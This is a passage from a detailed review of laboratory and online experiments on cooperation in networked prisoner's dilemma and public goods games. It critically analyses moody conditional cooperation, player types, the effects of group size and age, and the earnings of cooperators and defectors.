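Pooling can also produce the difference in slopes when no player is moody. Suppose that half the players always defect and the other half are plain conditional cooperators, who cooperate 20% of the time in an uncooperative neighbourhood and 80% of the time in a cooperative one, whatever they did last. If neighbourhoods stay the same from one round to the next, the pooled cooperation rate among players who just cooperated rises from 20% in uncooperative neighbourhoods to 80% in cooperative ones. Among players who just defected, it rises only from 9% to 13%, because most of them are steady defectors. This pattern looks very much like moody conditional cooperation,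 and shuffling would not reveal that it came from pooling.

Players in these experiments had different habits. In the second Madrid run, six players cooperated in every round and 33 never did. Those six were under 4% of the players, but because overall cooperation was only a little above 20%, they supplied about a sixth of all the choices made by players who had just cooperated. Grujić and colleagues also simulated a lattice on which everyone followed the same pooled rule. The simulation gave roughly the right level of cooperation, 28% for the first run and 22% for the second, but almost all the simulated players behaved alike. Their earnings varied much less than those of the real players, and the simulation did not reproduce the stubborn cooperators and defectors.

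Fixed habits might explain most of the gap in Zaragoza. The two lattice lines are 21 points apart at the average level of cooperation. If pupils had fixed personal rates of cooperation spread evenly between 0% and 77%, their average would match the observed one and the formula would give a gap of 21 points. The real rates ran from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, but most were in the middle, so they may have been slightly less spread out than that. The computer's automatic moves also account for some of the gap, which leaves less for habits to explain.

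Habits are a less convincing explanation for Brussels. Players' personal cooperation rates would have to vary about as much as if they were spread evenly between 0 and 100% to produce a gap of 35 points. Madrid provides better evidence, because Grujić and colleagues also drew the lines without the players who nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected. If the pattern had come from mixing steady defectors with plain conditional cooperators, removing those players should have made the line after defection slope upward, but it stayed flat or fell slightly. The remaining players could still have differed in their habits, but this result makes it likely that at least some people responded differently to their neighbours after defecting.

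Comparing each player only with themselves could show whether the gap comes from the last action or from differences between players. In the 80% and 20% example, neither player is more likely to cooperate after cooperating than after defecting, so the gap disappears when the two are analysed separately. A fuller analysis would use a multilevel model, a regression that gives each player a personal baseline and then estimates the effects of the last action, the context and their combination. It would also have to allow for the round, because a person who cooperates for 15 rounds and then stops looks "moody" in the same way as a mixed group does. Another option is to shuffle each player's actions in time, within short blocks of rounds, instead of moving them around the lattice. This would preserve personal habits and slow trends but break the link between one action and the next. If the gap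 were larger in the real data than in the shuffled data, the difference would come from the last action.

Nobody appears to have published such an analysis of the lattice experiments. Molina and colleagues came closest, with a model that gave each Zaragoza pupil a personal baseline. On the lattice, this cut the estimated effect of the neighbours' average earnings from 0.9 to 0.5 percentage points per unit, which suggests that pooling had exaggerated it. But they were studying differences between boys and girls, and used the pupil's last earnings as a predictor instead of the last action. Earnings depend on both the pupil's action and the neighbours' actions, so the model cannot isolate the effect of either. Adding the last action would not be enough, because their method assumes that personal baselines are unrelated to the predictors, and a person's last action depends on that person's habits.

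Grujić and Lenaerts say that their Brussels analysis covers average behaviour, and they leave individual types to later work. *Greater effects of mutual cooperation and defection on subsequent cooperation* used a method suited to that work, multilevel modelling, to study how the outcome of one round affected the next choice in simpler games. Of its 80 students, 40 played in fixed pairs and none played on a lattice.

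### How the rule differs from other strategies

Researchers define moody conditional cooperation differently. *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), which tests simulated players, requires players to be more likely to cooperate if they cooperated last time (hysteresis) and if most of their neighbours did (conditionality). This is looser than the formula because it does not require neighbours to matter more after cooperation than after defection. In *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017) found that cooperation in fixed groups of four rose with the others' cooperation after both actions, which meets only the looser definition. In the Zaragoza lattice, the slopes differ as the stricter definition requires, but they nearly cancel out, so pupils as a group would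 probably fail the test of conditionality.

The table compares the rule with other strategies that use one round of memory. It gives the chance of cooperating next when all of a player's neighbours cooperated and when none did, because these two extremes are the easiest to compare.

| | Cooperated, and all neighbours did | Cooperated, but no neighbour did | Defected, but all neighbours cooperated | Defected, and so did all neighbours |
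|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid, second run | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Zaragoza, lattice | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Plain conditional cooperation | High | Low | High | Low |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim retaliation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete inertia | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Plain conditional cooperators respond to their neighbours in the same way whether they themselves cooperated or defected in the previous round, and tit for tat is the extreme case. Both would return to cooperation once all their neighbours cooperated. In the fitted lines, players who had defected cooperated only about a fifth of the time when all their neighbours had cooperated, which is the clearest difference between these players and plain conditional cooperators.

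Complete inertia means repeating the last action regardless of what the neighbours do, for example out of inattention. It produces a wide gap between the lines but no slope, so the shuffling test is evidence that inertia isn't the whole explanation. Inertia may still explain much of the pattern, especially in Zaragoza, where the slopes are shallow. An individual-level analysis would separate inertia from fixed habits, because the gap would appear in the choices of a single person who tends to repeat actions, but not in those of a person with a fixed habit.

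A player using grim retaliation cooperates until others defect and then defects for good. Such a player needs to remember only one round, because if they defected in the last round, they defect again. The fitted players are more forgiving, and return to cooperation after about a quarter of their defections. The Madrid team compared early rounds with late ones and found little sign that these were grim players who occasionally cooperated at random.

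Win-stay, lose-shift is the only standard strategy in the table whose lines slope the same way as those in Zaragoza, up after cooperation and down after defection. With the Madrid and Zaragoza payoffs, both actions pay nothing when no neighbour cooperates and pay well when all of them do. Players differed most from this strategy in uncooperative neighbourhoods. After defecting among defectors, pupils in Zaragoza switched to cooperation 35% of the time, whereas the strict strategy would switch every time. The resemblance is one reason Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, could propose that players were repeating whatever had paid well.

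### Why players rarely returned to cooperation

In these studies, "mood" means only the player's last action, not an emotion. The questionnaires in Madrid and Zaragoza covered how people had made their decisions and whether they had taken their neighbours' actions into account, but not how they felt. Grujić and colleagues' suggestion that early disappointment puts people in a "defective mood" is a guess about the cause of the pattern.

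Grujić and colleagues also offer strategic explanations. A player who has just defected among cooperators earned 10 cents from each of them and may hope to exploit them again. This would explain why few defectors switched to cooperation when most of their neighbours were cooperating. It is less helpful in explaining why some switched when hardly any neighbours were cooperating. The researchers suggest that these players were trying to get cooperation started, either to exploit it later or because everyone would earn more. Many players described the aim of higher earnings for everyone in the questionnaire.

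The payoffs in Madrid and Zaragoza would encourage both kinds of behaviour, since a player surrounded by defectors could try to restart cooperation without losing anything, while one surrounded by cooperators gained most by defecting. But these payoffs cannot be the whole explanation, because the line after defection also fell in Plön, where cooperating lowered a player's payoff by the same amount in every context.

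Some of the switches may have had no purpose, like the random choices in Traulsen and colleagues' model of the Plön data. If people just tried the other action at random now and then, the line after defection would be flat, as it roughly was in Madrid and on the heterogeneous network in Zaragoza. On the Zaragoza lattice the line fell, with a slope about three times its standard error, so random switching does not explain everything there. Exploitation and attempts to restart cooperation would both produce a falling line, so the fitted lines are not enough to distinguish them.

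## The same rule in small groups and on other networks

If players respond to their own last action and to what the people around them just did, the moody pattern should appear even without a lattice. The Madrid team tested this by giving new players the same game in small closed groups, where everyone plays against everyone else. Grujić (2012) describes the experiment in *Models of social behaviour based on game theory*, and the team also published it as *Three is a crowd*.

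### Groups of two to five

In April 2011, 228 volunteers at Universidad Carlos III played 100 rounds in fixed groups of two, three, four or five. Each round, they chose one action to play against everyone else in their group, with the same payoffs as on the Madrid lattice. Players did not know how many rounds there would be.

In half the sessions, the computer occasionally changed a player's choice to create more of the highly cooperative situations that had been rare in Madrid. Players knew this could happen but not when it did. Grujić found only minor differences between the sessions with and without these changes.

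Cooperation started at about 60% or higher in groups of every size. In groups of three, four and five it then declined, much as it had on the lattices. In pairs it fell for about 20 rounds and then climbed to more than 80%. An earlier experiment with pairs lasted only 12 rounds and showed only the fall. Helbing and Yu's complaint that experiments stop too early would therefore have been right about pairs. The larger groups do not support it, since their cooperation did not recover in 100 rounds, far longer than any lattice group had kept the same neighbours.

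The moody pattern appeared at every group size, but players in pairs were more likely to cooperate again after defecting. They did so in the next round a little under half the time.

Simple arithmetic suggests why group size matters so much. Suppose each player who has just defected has a 0.45 probability of cooperating in the next round. Two defectors will return to cooperation together 20% of the time, and in pairs mutual cooperation usually lasted once it began. Five defectors will all return together only 2% of the time, and anyone who returns alone meets defectors and may well give up. Players in the larger groups also returned less often than those in pairs, which made a joint recovery even less likely. Another difference is that a player in a pair can respond to a defection without hurting anyone else.

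### Separating the last action from habit

The group experiment also helps show whether people respond to their own last action or have different habits, a question the lattice data left open. Burcu Eke, one of Grujić's co-authors, fitted a multilevel model that gave each player their own baseline and response to others' cooperation. The model estimates the odds of cooperating, meaning the probability of cooperating divided by the probability of defecting.

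Having cooperated in the previous round multiplied a player's odds of cooperating by 1.8. A player with a 50% chance of cooperating after defecting would have a 64% chance after cooperating. The effect of the partners' actions depended on group size.

| Group size | Odds multiplied by, for each partner who cooperated | Odds multiplied by, if all partners cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
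| 3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

In pairs, the partner's last action mattered much more than the player's own. In the larger groups, a single partner's action mattered less than the player's own, but all the partners' actions together mattered more.

Because the model allows for personal baselines, differences in fixed habits should not produce the 1.8 by themselves. A slow change in habits still could, since the model has no term for the round, but then the action from two rounds ago should also help predict the next one. When the team added that earlier action to the model, it made no significant difference. This analysis is better evidence for an effect of the last action than the pooled lines from the lattices, but it covers only half of the rule. The model assumes that partners' actions have the same effect whether a player has just cooperated or defected, so it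 cannot test whether people respond to others mainly after cooperating.

Grujić concludes from the model that people differ a good deal in their initial generosity and much less in how strongly they reciprocate. The estimated spread was 0.86 for generosity and 0.33 for reciprocity, both in log-odds. But the reciprocity figure is per cooperating partner. If all four partners in a group of five cooperate, differences in reciprocity add up to a spread of 4 × 0.33 = 1.32, larger than the spread in generosity. The average response in groups of five was 0.21 per partner, so with a spread of 0.33 around it, about a quarter of players would have become less cooperative as more partners cooperated. The conclusion holds for pairs, where each player has one partner. In larger groups, people seem to differ a lot in both respects.

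The thesis also describes pairs as having a higher baseline of cooperation than larger groups, but the comparisons in its appendix show no significant difference. Players did respond more strongly to each other in pairs than in larger groups.

### Age

Nearly all the players so far were students or pupils in their last years of school. Gutiérrez-Roig, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014), in *Transition from reciprocal cooperation to persistent behaviour in social dilemmas*, compared people of different ages and found that young teenagers responded mostly to what the others had done, whatever they had done themselves. As people aged through midlife, they became more likely to repeat their own last action. Average cooperation did not depend on age, except that the elderly cooperated more.

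Much of the evidence came from a board game fair in Barcelona in December 2012, where 168 visitors played for money. *Citizen Science practices for Computational Social Sciences research* (2015) describes the set-up. The visitors played 25 rounds in 42 groups of four, with seven age categories and a control category that mixed ages. Each category had only about five groups, and players in a group influenced one another, so the results for any one age category are imprecise. The team also ran sessions at a school, which added evidence on teenagers.

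If the result holds, young teenagers are closer to plain conditional cooperators than adults are, and the moody pattern develops partly with age. Adults may have stronger moods or just more settled habits, since either would make them more likely to repeat an action.

### What happens when neighbours never change their behaviour

Controlling what some of the neighbours do is the cleanest way to tell whether players respond to their neighbours or their neighbours respond to them. Suri and Watts (2011) did this in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, with people they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

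Each game had 24 positions, each with five neighbours, and lasted ten rounds. Players received 10 points a round and could contribute any number of them. Each contributed point returned 0.4 points to the contributor and gave 0.4 to each of the five neighbours, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the neighbours gained 2 in total. The researchers arranged the positions in five networks, ranging from four separate groups of six, in which all of a player's neighbours were also each other's neighbours, to a random network, in which few of them were.

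In 23 games with only human players, contributions declined in much the same way on all five networks, with no significant difference in any round. Suri and Watts then ran 30 games in which a computer played four positions. It contributed either all 10 points or nothing in every round, and almost every human had exactly one computer-played neighbour. The humans did not know that a computer was playing.

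People contributed more when the computer contributed everything and less when it contributed nothing. Since the computer ignored what they did, the influence could run only from the computer to the players. This is the strongest evidence in any of these experiments that people respond to their neighbours. The result does not show whether players were moody, because Suri and Watts did not separate them by their own contributions in the previous round.

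The 20 humans responded moderately to the generous computer players. For each extra point a computer player contributed, the humans together contributed 0.80 to 1.38 more points, depending on the network. Each computer player had five neighbours, so this was about 0.16 to 0.28 points per neighbour. People who exactly matched their neighbours' average contribution would have added about half a point each over the ten rounds, because they would also have responded to one another's increases.

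The generous players' effect did not spread beyond their immediate neighbours. In another 20 games, Suri and Watts placed the four generous computer players in two adjacent pairs, so that some people had two of them as neighbours and others were two steps away from the nearest. The people two steps away contributed slightly less than people in the same positions had in the all-human games. Those next to two generous players contributed more than people with none nearby, but less than people with just one. Suri and Watts suggest that a very generous neighbourhood tempts people to free ride. That would also fit the results on the Zaragoza lattice, where players who had just defected were less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated.

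This contradicts the well-known claim in *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks* (Fowler and Christakis, 2010) that cooperation spreads through up to three degrees of separation. The data for that claim came from groups whose members changed every round. Suri and Watts point out that "distance" in such data partly links a player's current behaviour to the same player's earlier behaviour, so persistence can look like contagion. Their experiment kept the network fixed and changed only what was played at certain positions, which makes it the better test of spread between neighbours.

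The results also help explain why the shape of the network made no difference. A player's neighbours behaved more alike when they were connected to each other, so tightly knit neighbourhoods reinforced behaviour. But they reinforced low contributions as well as high ones, and the effects cancelled out.

### Letting players move

In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let players move away from bad neighbours, as people can on a real landscape. Eighty students in Lausanne played in sessions of 20 on an 8 by 8 grid, which left more than two thirds of the cells empty. In each round, players chose an action, could then move to an adjacent empty cell, and finally played against whoever was in the surrounding cells. The payoffs were T = 8, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0. Players saw their neighbours' actions but not their earnings.

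Cooperation began at about 40% and settled near 20%, even though players could move. Small clusters of cooperators formed but fell apart within a few rounds as the cooperators at the edge moved away or started to defect. Antonioni and colleagues contrast this with experiments in which people choose their partners one at a time, where cooperation rises. A player who moves away from a defector also leaves any cooperators on that side.

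Cooperators moved somewhat more often than defectors. A cooperator loses nothing by having a defecting neighbour in this game, so Antonioni and colleagues interpreted the movement that continued late in the game as spite, meant to deny defectors their profit. But since moving was free, players may simply have been hoping to land beside a cooperator.

The moody pattern appeared again among the players who cooperated between 10% and 50% of the time. Fixed habits are a weaker explanation within this narrower group. If these players' personal rates were spread evenly over that range, habits alone would make cooperation only about 6 percentage points more common after cooperating than after defecting. The pattern also cannot have come from copying the best-paid neighbour, since nobody could see who that was.

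### When a fixed network does help

Cooperation declined on small and large lattices, on uneven networks and on clustered ones, which seems to be strong evidence that networks don't sustain cooperation. The exception is that Rand and colleagues found stable cooperation on fixed networks when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours.

Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2018), in *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties*, use a small example to show where the condition comes from. Each player on a lattice has four neighbours, and cooperating costs 1 per neighbour and gives each neighbour r. In a two-by-two block of cooperators, each has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2r − 4. A defector beside the block has one cooperating neighbour and earns r. The cooperators earn more than the defector if 2r − 4 > r, which means r > 4, the number of neighbours.

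Theorists first derived the condition for players who imitate successful neighbours, but Rand and colleagues' result does not show that people imitate them. Dercole and colleagues reach a similar condition with simulated players who never imitate. These players estimate what they would earn over the next several rounds from defecting or from conditional cooperation, and choose whichever earns more. If they look only one round ahead, they always defect. The simulated cooperators can also refuse to play with an exploiter for a while, but people in the lattice experiments could not do this.

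The claim that networks are irrelevant therefore holds for the payoffs that most of these experiments used, but not necessarily for others. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* lists low benefit-to-cost ratios among the possible reasons why experiments failed to find the clusters that theory predicted.

| Experiment | Benefit-to-cost ratio | Neighbours per player | Cooperation |
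|---|---|---|---|
| Plön lattice | 3 | 4 | Fell |
| Mechanical Turk networks | 3.3 | 5 | Fell |
| Moving players in Lausanne | 3 | 2.4 at first, later about 4 | Fell |
| Madrid lattice | 2.3 or more, depending on the neighbours | 8 | Fell |
| Zaragoza lattice | 2.3 or more, depending on the neighbours | 4 | Fell |
| Groups of three | 2.3 or more, depending on the partners | 2 | Fell |
| Pairs | 2.3 or more, depending on the partner | 1 | Fell, then rose |

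The networks in Plön and on Mechanical Turk clearly did not meet the condition. The Lausanne players met it at first, but they crowded together until they had more neighbours than the ratio allowed. The condition also assumes fixed neighbours, which they did not have. Groups of three met the condition, and cooperation still fell. This is not a real counterexample, because the condition is for large networks in which each player meets only a few of the others, and a group of three is too small for a cluster to form.

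In the Madrid and Zaragoza experiments, the benefit-to-cost ratio fell as more neighbours cooperated, because cooperating reduced a player's earnings only against neighbours who cooperated. The ratio was 12.3 when a quarter of the neighbours cooperated, 5.7 when half did and 2.3 when all did. It exceeded the required 8 on the Madrid lattice only when two or fewer neighbours cooperated, and the required 4 on the Zaragoza lattice only when two or fewer of the four did.

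Neither experiment can confirm or refute the rule, which assumes a constant cost. In both, the ratio of benefit to cost depended on how many neighbours cooperated, and the rule does not settle which ratio should count. By the end most neighbourhoods had few cooperators, so a typical player met the condition, yet cooperation did not recover. But a cluster of cooperators has to survive where most neighbours cooperate, and there the ratio fell well short in both experiments. A fair test on a lattice like Madrid's would need a fixed cost and a benefit more than eight times that cost.

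## Player types and what each type earned

Cooperation declined in most of these experiments, but individual players differed. On the Madrid lattice, some hardly ever cooperated and a few nearly always did, yet the team reported that both groups earned about as much as the conditional cooperators. That comparison depends on how the team sorted players into types.

### How the Madrid team sorted its players

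Grujić and colleagues first set aside everyone who made the same choice in every round. They then looked for players who made one choice more than two thirds of the time, however many neighbours had just cooperated. They classified everyone else as moody conditional cooperators. They sorted the 169 players again for each part of the session.

| | First run | Control | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
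| Always cooperated | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Mostly cooperated | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Conditional cooperators | 125 | 92 | 91 |
| Mostly defected | 26 | 36 | 36 |
| Always defected | 15 | 38 | 33 |

With the "always" and "mostly" groups combined, the first run had 3 steady cooperators, 125 conditional cooperators and 41 steady defectors. The second had 9, 91 and 69. Steady cooperators and defectors together made up 26% of players in the first run and 46% in the second. The team found the types consistent with the players' questionnaire answers.

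The conditional cooperators are the players who fit none of the other types. As a group they responded to their neighbours in the moody way, but a player could be included without responding to anything. A player who tossed a coin every round would have counted as a conditional cooperator. Some steady defectors might have counted too, because players met some contexts only once or twice. Someone who defects 75% of the time whatever the neighbours do has a 44% chance of cooperating at least once in two rounds. If the team applied its rule strictly to every context, cooperating once would have been enough to exclude that player from the steady group. The counts of 125 and 91 are therefore best read as upper limits on the number of people who followed the moody rule.

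The two-thirds boundary for steady players is also a choice. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), a modelling paper that drew on the Madrid results, describes them as people who chose one action with a probability above 0.8. This matters because the average player in the second run defected a little under 80% of the time. Someone who defected that often regardless of context would be a steady defector under the two-thirds rule but a conditional cooperator under the stricter one.

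### Why identical players could not match the earnings

The team's main evidence that players differed came from two simulations. In one, all 169 simulated players followed the same fitted rule, and their earnings varied less than the real players' did. The rule gives everyone a chance of changing their action each round, so over a long run they all cooperate at roughly the same rate. Under the second run's rule, a player returns to cooperation after 21% of defections and so has about a one-in-a-million chance of defecting in all 58 rounds, yet 33 of the 169 real players did so.

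Lasting differences in behaviour between players widen the spread of earnings in two ways. A player's own habit matters because a defector earns 10 cents from each cooperating neighbour, while a cooperator earns 7. The neighbours' habits can matter even more. If everyone cooperated 22% of the time, a player would have about 1.8 cooperating neighbours in a typical round and earn about 16 cents. Replacing just one of the eight neighbours with a person who always cooperates would add about 7 cents a round. When all players follow the same rule, every neighbour is about average in the long run, so no player's position stays better or worse than the others'.

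In the other simulation, Grujić and colleagues used the actual number of players of each type. The steady players acted as their type did, and the conditional cooperators followed a moody rule fitted to that group alone. Cooperation settled at 28% for the first run and 23% for the second, about the same as in the simulation with identical players. The mixed population matched the real spread of earnings and individual cooperation rates much more closely, particularly in the second run.

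Part of this success was guaranteed, because the team took the number of steady players from the data and so built in people who never cooperated. Matching the earnings was a harder test, since the team did not put those in directly. But any lasting differences between players, including habits that varied smoothly from one person to the next, would have widened the spread of earnings. The simulations are therefore good evidence that players were not identical, but much weaker evidence that they fell into three distinct types.

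### Distinct kinds of player or cuts in a continuum

In Zaragoza, a few pupils cooperated in more than 70% of rounds and a sizeable group in less than 20%, with most in between. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues describe the distribution as "practically continuous". They still conclude that the results are compatible with at least three basic strategies, which is true but uninformative, because any continuous range of behaviour can be divided into three groups.

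Steady cooperators, one of the three types, were missing in Plön. In their joint comparison of the experiments, Grujić and colleagues report that none of the 240 students with fixed neighbours cooperated in more than 65% of rounds. At Madrid's rate, there would have been between 4 and 13 steady cooperators among them. The researchers suggest that the payoffs of Plön's strict dilemma discouraged people from cooperating steadily. If they are right, steady cooperation is partly a response to the game and not just a trait that a fixed share of people have.

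The Madrid players who never cooperated are the best candidates for a distinct kind of player, because 33 people at exactly zero cooperation are hard to explain as the tail of a smooth distribution. But even if steady defectors are a distinct kind, people can become one quickly. There were 41 in the first run and 69 in the second, so at least 28 people moved into that category within a single session, whether or not they did so through learning. Each type's earnings are therefore those of people who behaved a certain way during one run, and the same person could belong to a different type an hour later.

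### What the Madrid team claimed about earnings

Grujić and colleagues plotted histograms of each type's earnings and concluded that the distribution was the same for every type. In the first run, they saw a slight advantage for defectors, which they attributed to the long initial period of high cooperation. The advantage disappeared in the second run. They argued that players therefore had no real incentive, on average, to change how they played, and that this supported the coexistence of the types. Grujić and colleagues examined whether such a mix of types could last in a later model.

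The separate curves for each type in their figure come from the mixed simulation. For the real players, the figure shows one histogram of everyone's earnings, along with mean earnings and error bars that span two standard deviations. Wide, overlapping histograms do not show that the types earned the same on average, because the histograms would overlap heavily even if cooperating substantially reduced earnings. With 1.8 cooperating neighbours, a person who always cooperates earns about 5 cents a round less than one who always defects. Over the 58 rounds of the second run, the difference is about €3, nearly a third of what the average player would have earned. But a single steadily cooperative neighbour adds more than 5 cents a round, so a lucky cooperator can easily earn more than an unlucky defector.

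The explanation for the first run is also incomplete. High cooperation widens the gap in cents but does not change the ratio. A defector and a cooperator with the same number of cooperating neighbours earn in the ratio of 10 to 7, whether they have one such neighbour or four. When cooperation fell, the gap should have shrunk in cents without disappearing, unless the cooperators also had neighbours who cooperated more.

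### An earlier finding of equal earnings

The Madrid team pointed out that an earlier public goods experiment had found a similar result. Kurzban and Houser (2005), in *Experiments investigating cooperative types in humans*, divided their players into cooperators, free riders and reciprocators, who contributed more when they expected others to. They reported that the three types had "statistically identical" earnings and concluded that the population was in a stable equilibrium.

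*Conditional Cooperation and Group Dynamics*, an earlier working paper (Houser and Kurzban, 2003), details the design and earnings of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty-four students at the University of Arizona played in groups of four. In each game, every player divided 50 tokens between a private account, which paid its owner 1 cent per token, and a group account, which paid each of the four members half a cent per token. Contributing a token therefore cost its owner a net half cent and earned the group 2 cents.

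Everyone first chose a contribution at the same time. Players then took turns, and on each turn a player saw what the group had contributed so far and could change their own contribution. The game stopped at a point they could not predict, and only the contributions in place then counted. New groups formed for each game, and everyone played at least seven games.

Houser and Kurzban fitted a straight line relating each player's contributions to those of the others. They classified a player as a free rider if the line stayed below 25 tokens (half the endowment), a cooperator if it never fell below 25, and a conditional cooperator if it rose and crossed 25. Three players fitted none of these types.

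| | Players | Average final contribution | Average earnings per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free riders | 17 | 7.3 tokens | 76.5 cents |
| Conditional cooperators | 53 | 24.5 tokens | 71.7 cents |
| Cooperators | 11 | 36.7 tokens | 70.4 cents |

Free riders earned about 9% more than cooperators and 7% more than conditional cooperators. Earnings per game had a standard deviation of roughly 20 cents, which makes such gaps hard to detect with so few players, and a test that finds no significant difference does not show that two averages are equal. The Economist's *Games people play* (2005) nevertheless reported that the three strategies had the same average payoffs. It also reported that 81 of the 84 players fell unambiguously into one type, although Houser and Kurzban themselves call the 25-token boundary arbitrary.

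Cooperators contributed 29 tokens more than free riders, which cost them nearly 15 cents a game, but they earned only 6 cents less. The earnings imply that the other three group members together contributed about 78 tokens when grouped with a cooperator and about 60 when grouped with a free rider. This difference made up almost 9 of the 15 cents. Conditional cooperators could see the group's contributions and match them before the game ended, so generous players had a good chance of benefiting from reciprocity.

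The experiment also gives better evidence than Madrid that types persist. Houser and Kurzban sorted people by their first seven games and checked the results against later games, which only some sessions had time for. Conditional cooperators behaved almost exactly as before, and the mix of types in a group predicted how much it would contribute. Free riders were less consistent. For each extra token that the others gave on average, they gave about 0.2 tokens more in the first seven games, but more than 0.8 in the later ones. They still contributed less than the others.

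*Public Goods Games in Japan* (Ishii and Kurzban, 2008) replicated the study with 60 students at Hokkaido University, who played the same game for yen. It found 15 free riders, 43 conditional cooperators and two unconditional cooperators, whose median earnings per game were 72.5, 70 and 50 yen respectively. A player who kept every token in a group where nobody contributed would also have earned 50 yen. The test found no significant difference between the types, even though the unconditional cooperators' median was nearly a third lower than the others'. With only two people in that category, the result is weak evidence that the types earned the same.

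### How earnings fell with cooperation

Four years after the Madrid paper, Grujić and colleagues analyzed earnings in the joint comparison without sorting players into types. They plotted each player's earnings, divided by the average for that experiment, against the share of rounds in which the player had cooperated. In all three experiments, people who cooperated more earned less. The slopes were −0.61 in Plön, −0.64 in Madrid and −0.50 in Zaragoza, and chance would produce slopes like these less than once in a thousand times. The researchers concluded that someone who always defects can earn twice as much as someone who always cooperates.

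A fitted line of this kind passes through the average player, who by definition earns 1. If the average player in Madrid cooperated in 30% of rounds, then on this line a person who never cooperated would earn 1.19 times the average (1 + 0.64 × 0.30), and a person who always cooperated would earn 0.55 times the average (1 − 0.64 × 0.70). The table repeats the calculation for the other experiments, using average cooperation rates of 27% for Plön and 38.6% for Zaragoza. Its last column shows what a steady cooperator would earn as a share of a steady defector's earnings if both had the same number of cooperating neighbours.

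| | Always defects | Always cooperates | Cooperator's share of defector's earnings | Share with equally cooperative neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plön | 1.16 | 0.55 | 48% | 45% |
| Madrid, first run | 1.19 | 0.55 | 46% | 70% |
| Zaragoza | 1.19 | 0.69 | 58% | 70% |

In Plön, the slope of the line matches the direct cost of cooperating almost exactly, so neighbours can have done little to repay cooperators. In Madrid and Zaragoza, cooperators seem to have done even worse than the direct cost implies. This may be partly because people who cooperated more than average did much of it in the early rounds, when many neighbours cooperated and cooperating cost the most. If so, the fitted lines exaggerate how much a person would lose by cooperating in every round. Very few people did that, and in Plön nobody came close, so the figures for steady cooperators are extrapolated beyond most of the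 data. Steady defectors in Madrid and Zaragoza probably earned less than twice as much as steady cooperators, but the negative slopes do not depend on the few steady cooperators.

The Madrid figures come from the same 47 rounds in which the team had earlier seen only a slight advantage for defectors. The two descriptions are easier to reconcile if we compare less extreme players. According to the line, a steady defector who cooperated in 10% of rounds would earn 1.13 times the average, and a conditional cooperator who did so in 35% would earn 0.97 times. That gap of about 17% is easy to miss when comparing two wide histograms, but it is hardly negligible. Later modellers have treated it as established that players who cooperate more earn less. *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* lists this among the findings that a realistic simulation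 of human players should reproduce.

The comparison did not include the second Madrid run, where the team had reported that the defectors' advantage disappeared. That part of the claim has therefore not been tested in the same way, and its evidence on steady cooperators comes from nine people. The same plot for the second run's 58 rounds would show whether earnings still fell as cooperation rose among all 169 players.

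### What steady cooperators would need

With the Madrid payoffs, a steady cooperator needs 43% more cooperating neighbours than a steady defector (10/7 as many) to earn the same. At the second run's 22% cooperation, a defector with average neighbours has 1.76 who cooperate in a typical round, so a cooperator would need 2.51 to match the defector's earnings.

Reciprocity could explain some of the difference, because conditional cooperators are more likely to keep cooperating when a neighbour cooperates. A player who cooperates with probability a after cooperating and q after defecting will cooperate in q / (1 − a + q) of rounds in the long run. If all eight neighbours follow the rule fitted to the second run, and everyone else around them cooperates 22% of the time, each neighbour will cooperate in about 28% of rounds next to a steady defector and 31.5% next to a steady cooperator.

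This gives the cooperator about 12% more cooperating neighbours than the defector, well short of the 43% needed to match the defector's earnings, so the cooperator earns 78% as much. The assumption favours the cooperator, since four in ten players were steady defectors who would hardly have responded at all. In the first run, the fitted rule was much flatter, and the same calculation gives the cooperator only about 3% more cooperating neighbours. Each player is only one of the eight people a neighbour sees, which limits how much anyone can gain by setting an example.

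Cooperators could also do better by being next to each other. For each type, Grujić and colleagues calculated the average number of neighbours of the same type a player had, and compared the results with 1,000 random shufflings.

| | Like neighbours in the experiment | Average after shuffling | Standard deviation after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators, first run | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Cooperators, second run | 1.33 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
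| Defectors, first run | 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.24 |
| Defectors, second run | 2.96 | 3.24 | 0.18 |

The nine cooperators in the second run had more than three times as many cooperators next to them as chance would predict, a difference of 3.4 standard deviations. The evidence for the team's view that defectors tended to avoid being next to each other is weak, because the differences are only 1.1 and 1.6 standard deviations, which chance produces fairly often. The conditional cooperators were spread about as evenly as chance would predict.

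The slight clustering was almost enough to make up the difference in earnings between steady cooperators and steady defectors. Steady cooperators had, on average, 0.94 more steady cooperators as neighbours than expected. If those neighbours cooperated 95% of the time instead of the usual 22%, they added about 0.7 cooperating neighbours a round, close to the 0.75 a steady cooperator needed to match a defector's earnings. Clustering alone would therefore bring steady cooperators to about 17 cents a round, compared with 17.6 for a steady defector with average neighbours. A little reciprocity from the other neighbours could make up the rest, so equal earnings in the second run are plausible. The first run is consistent with this explanation, since none of its three steady cooperators were neighbours and defectors earned more.

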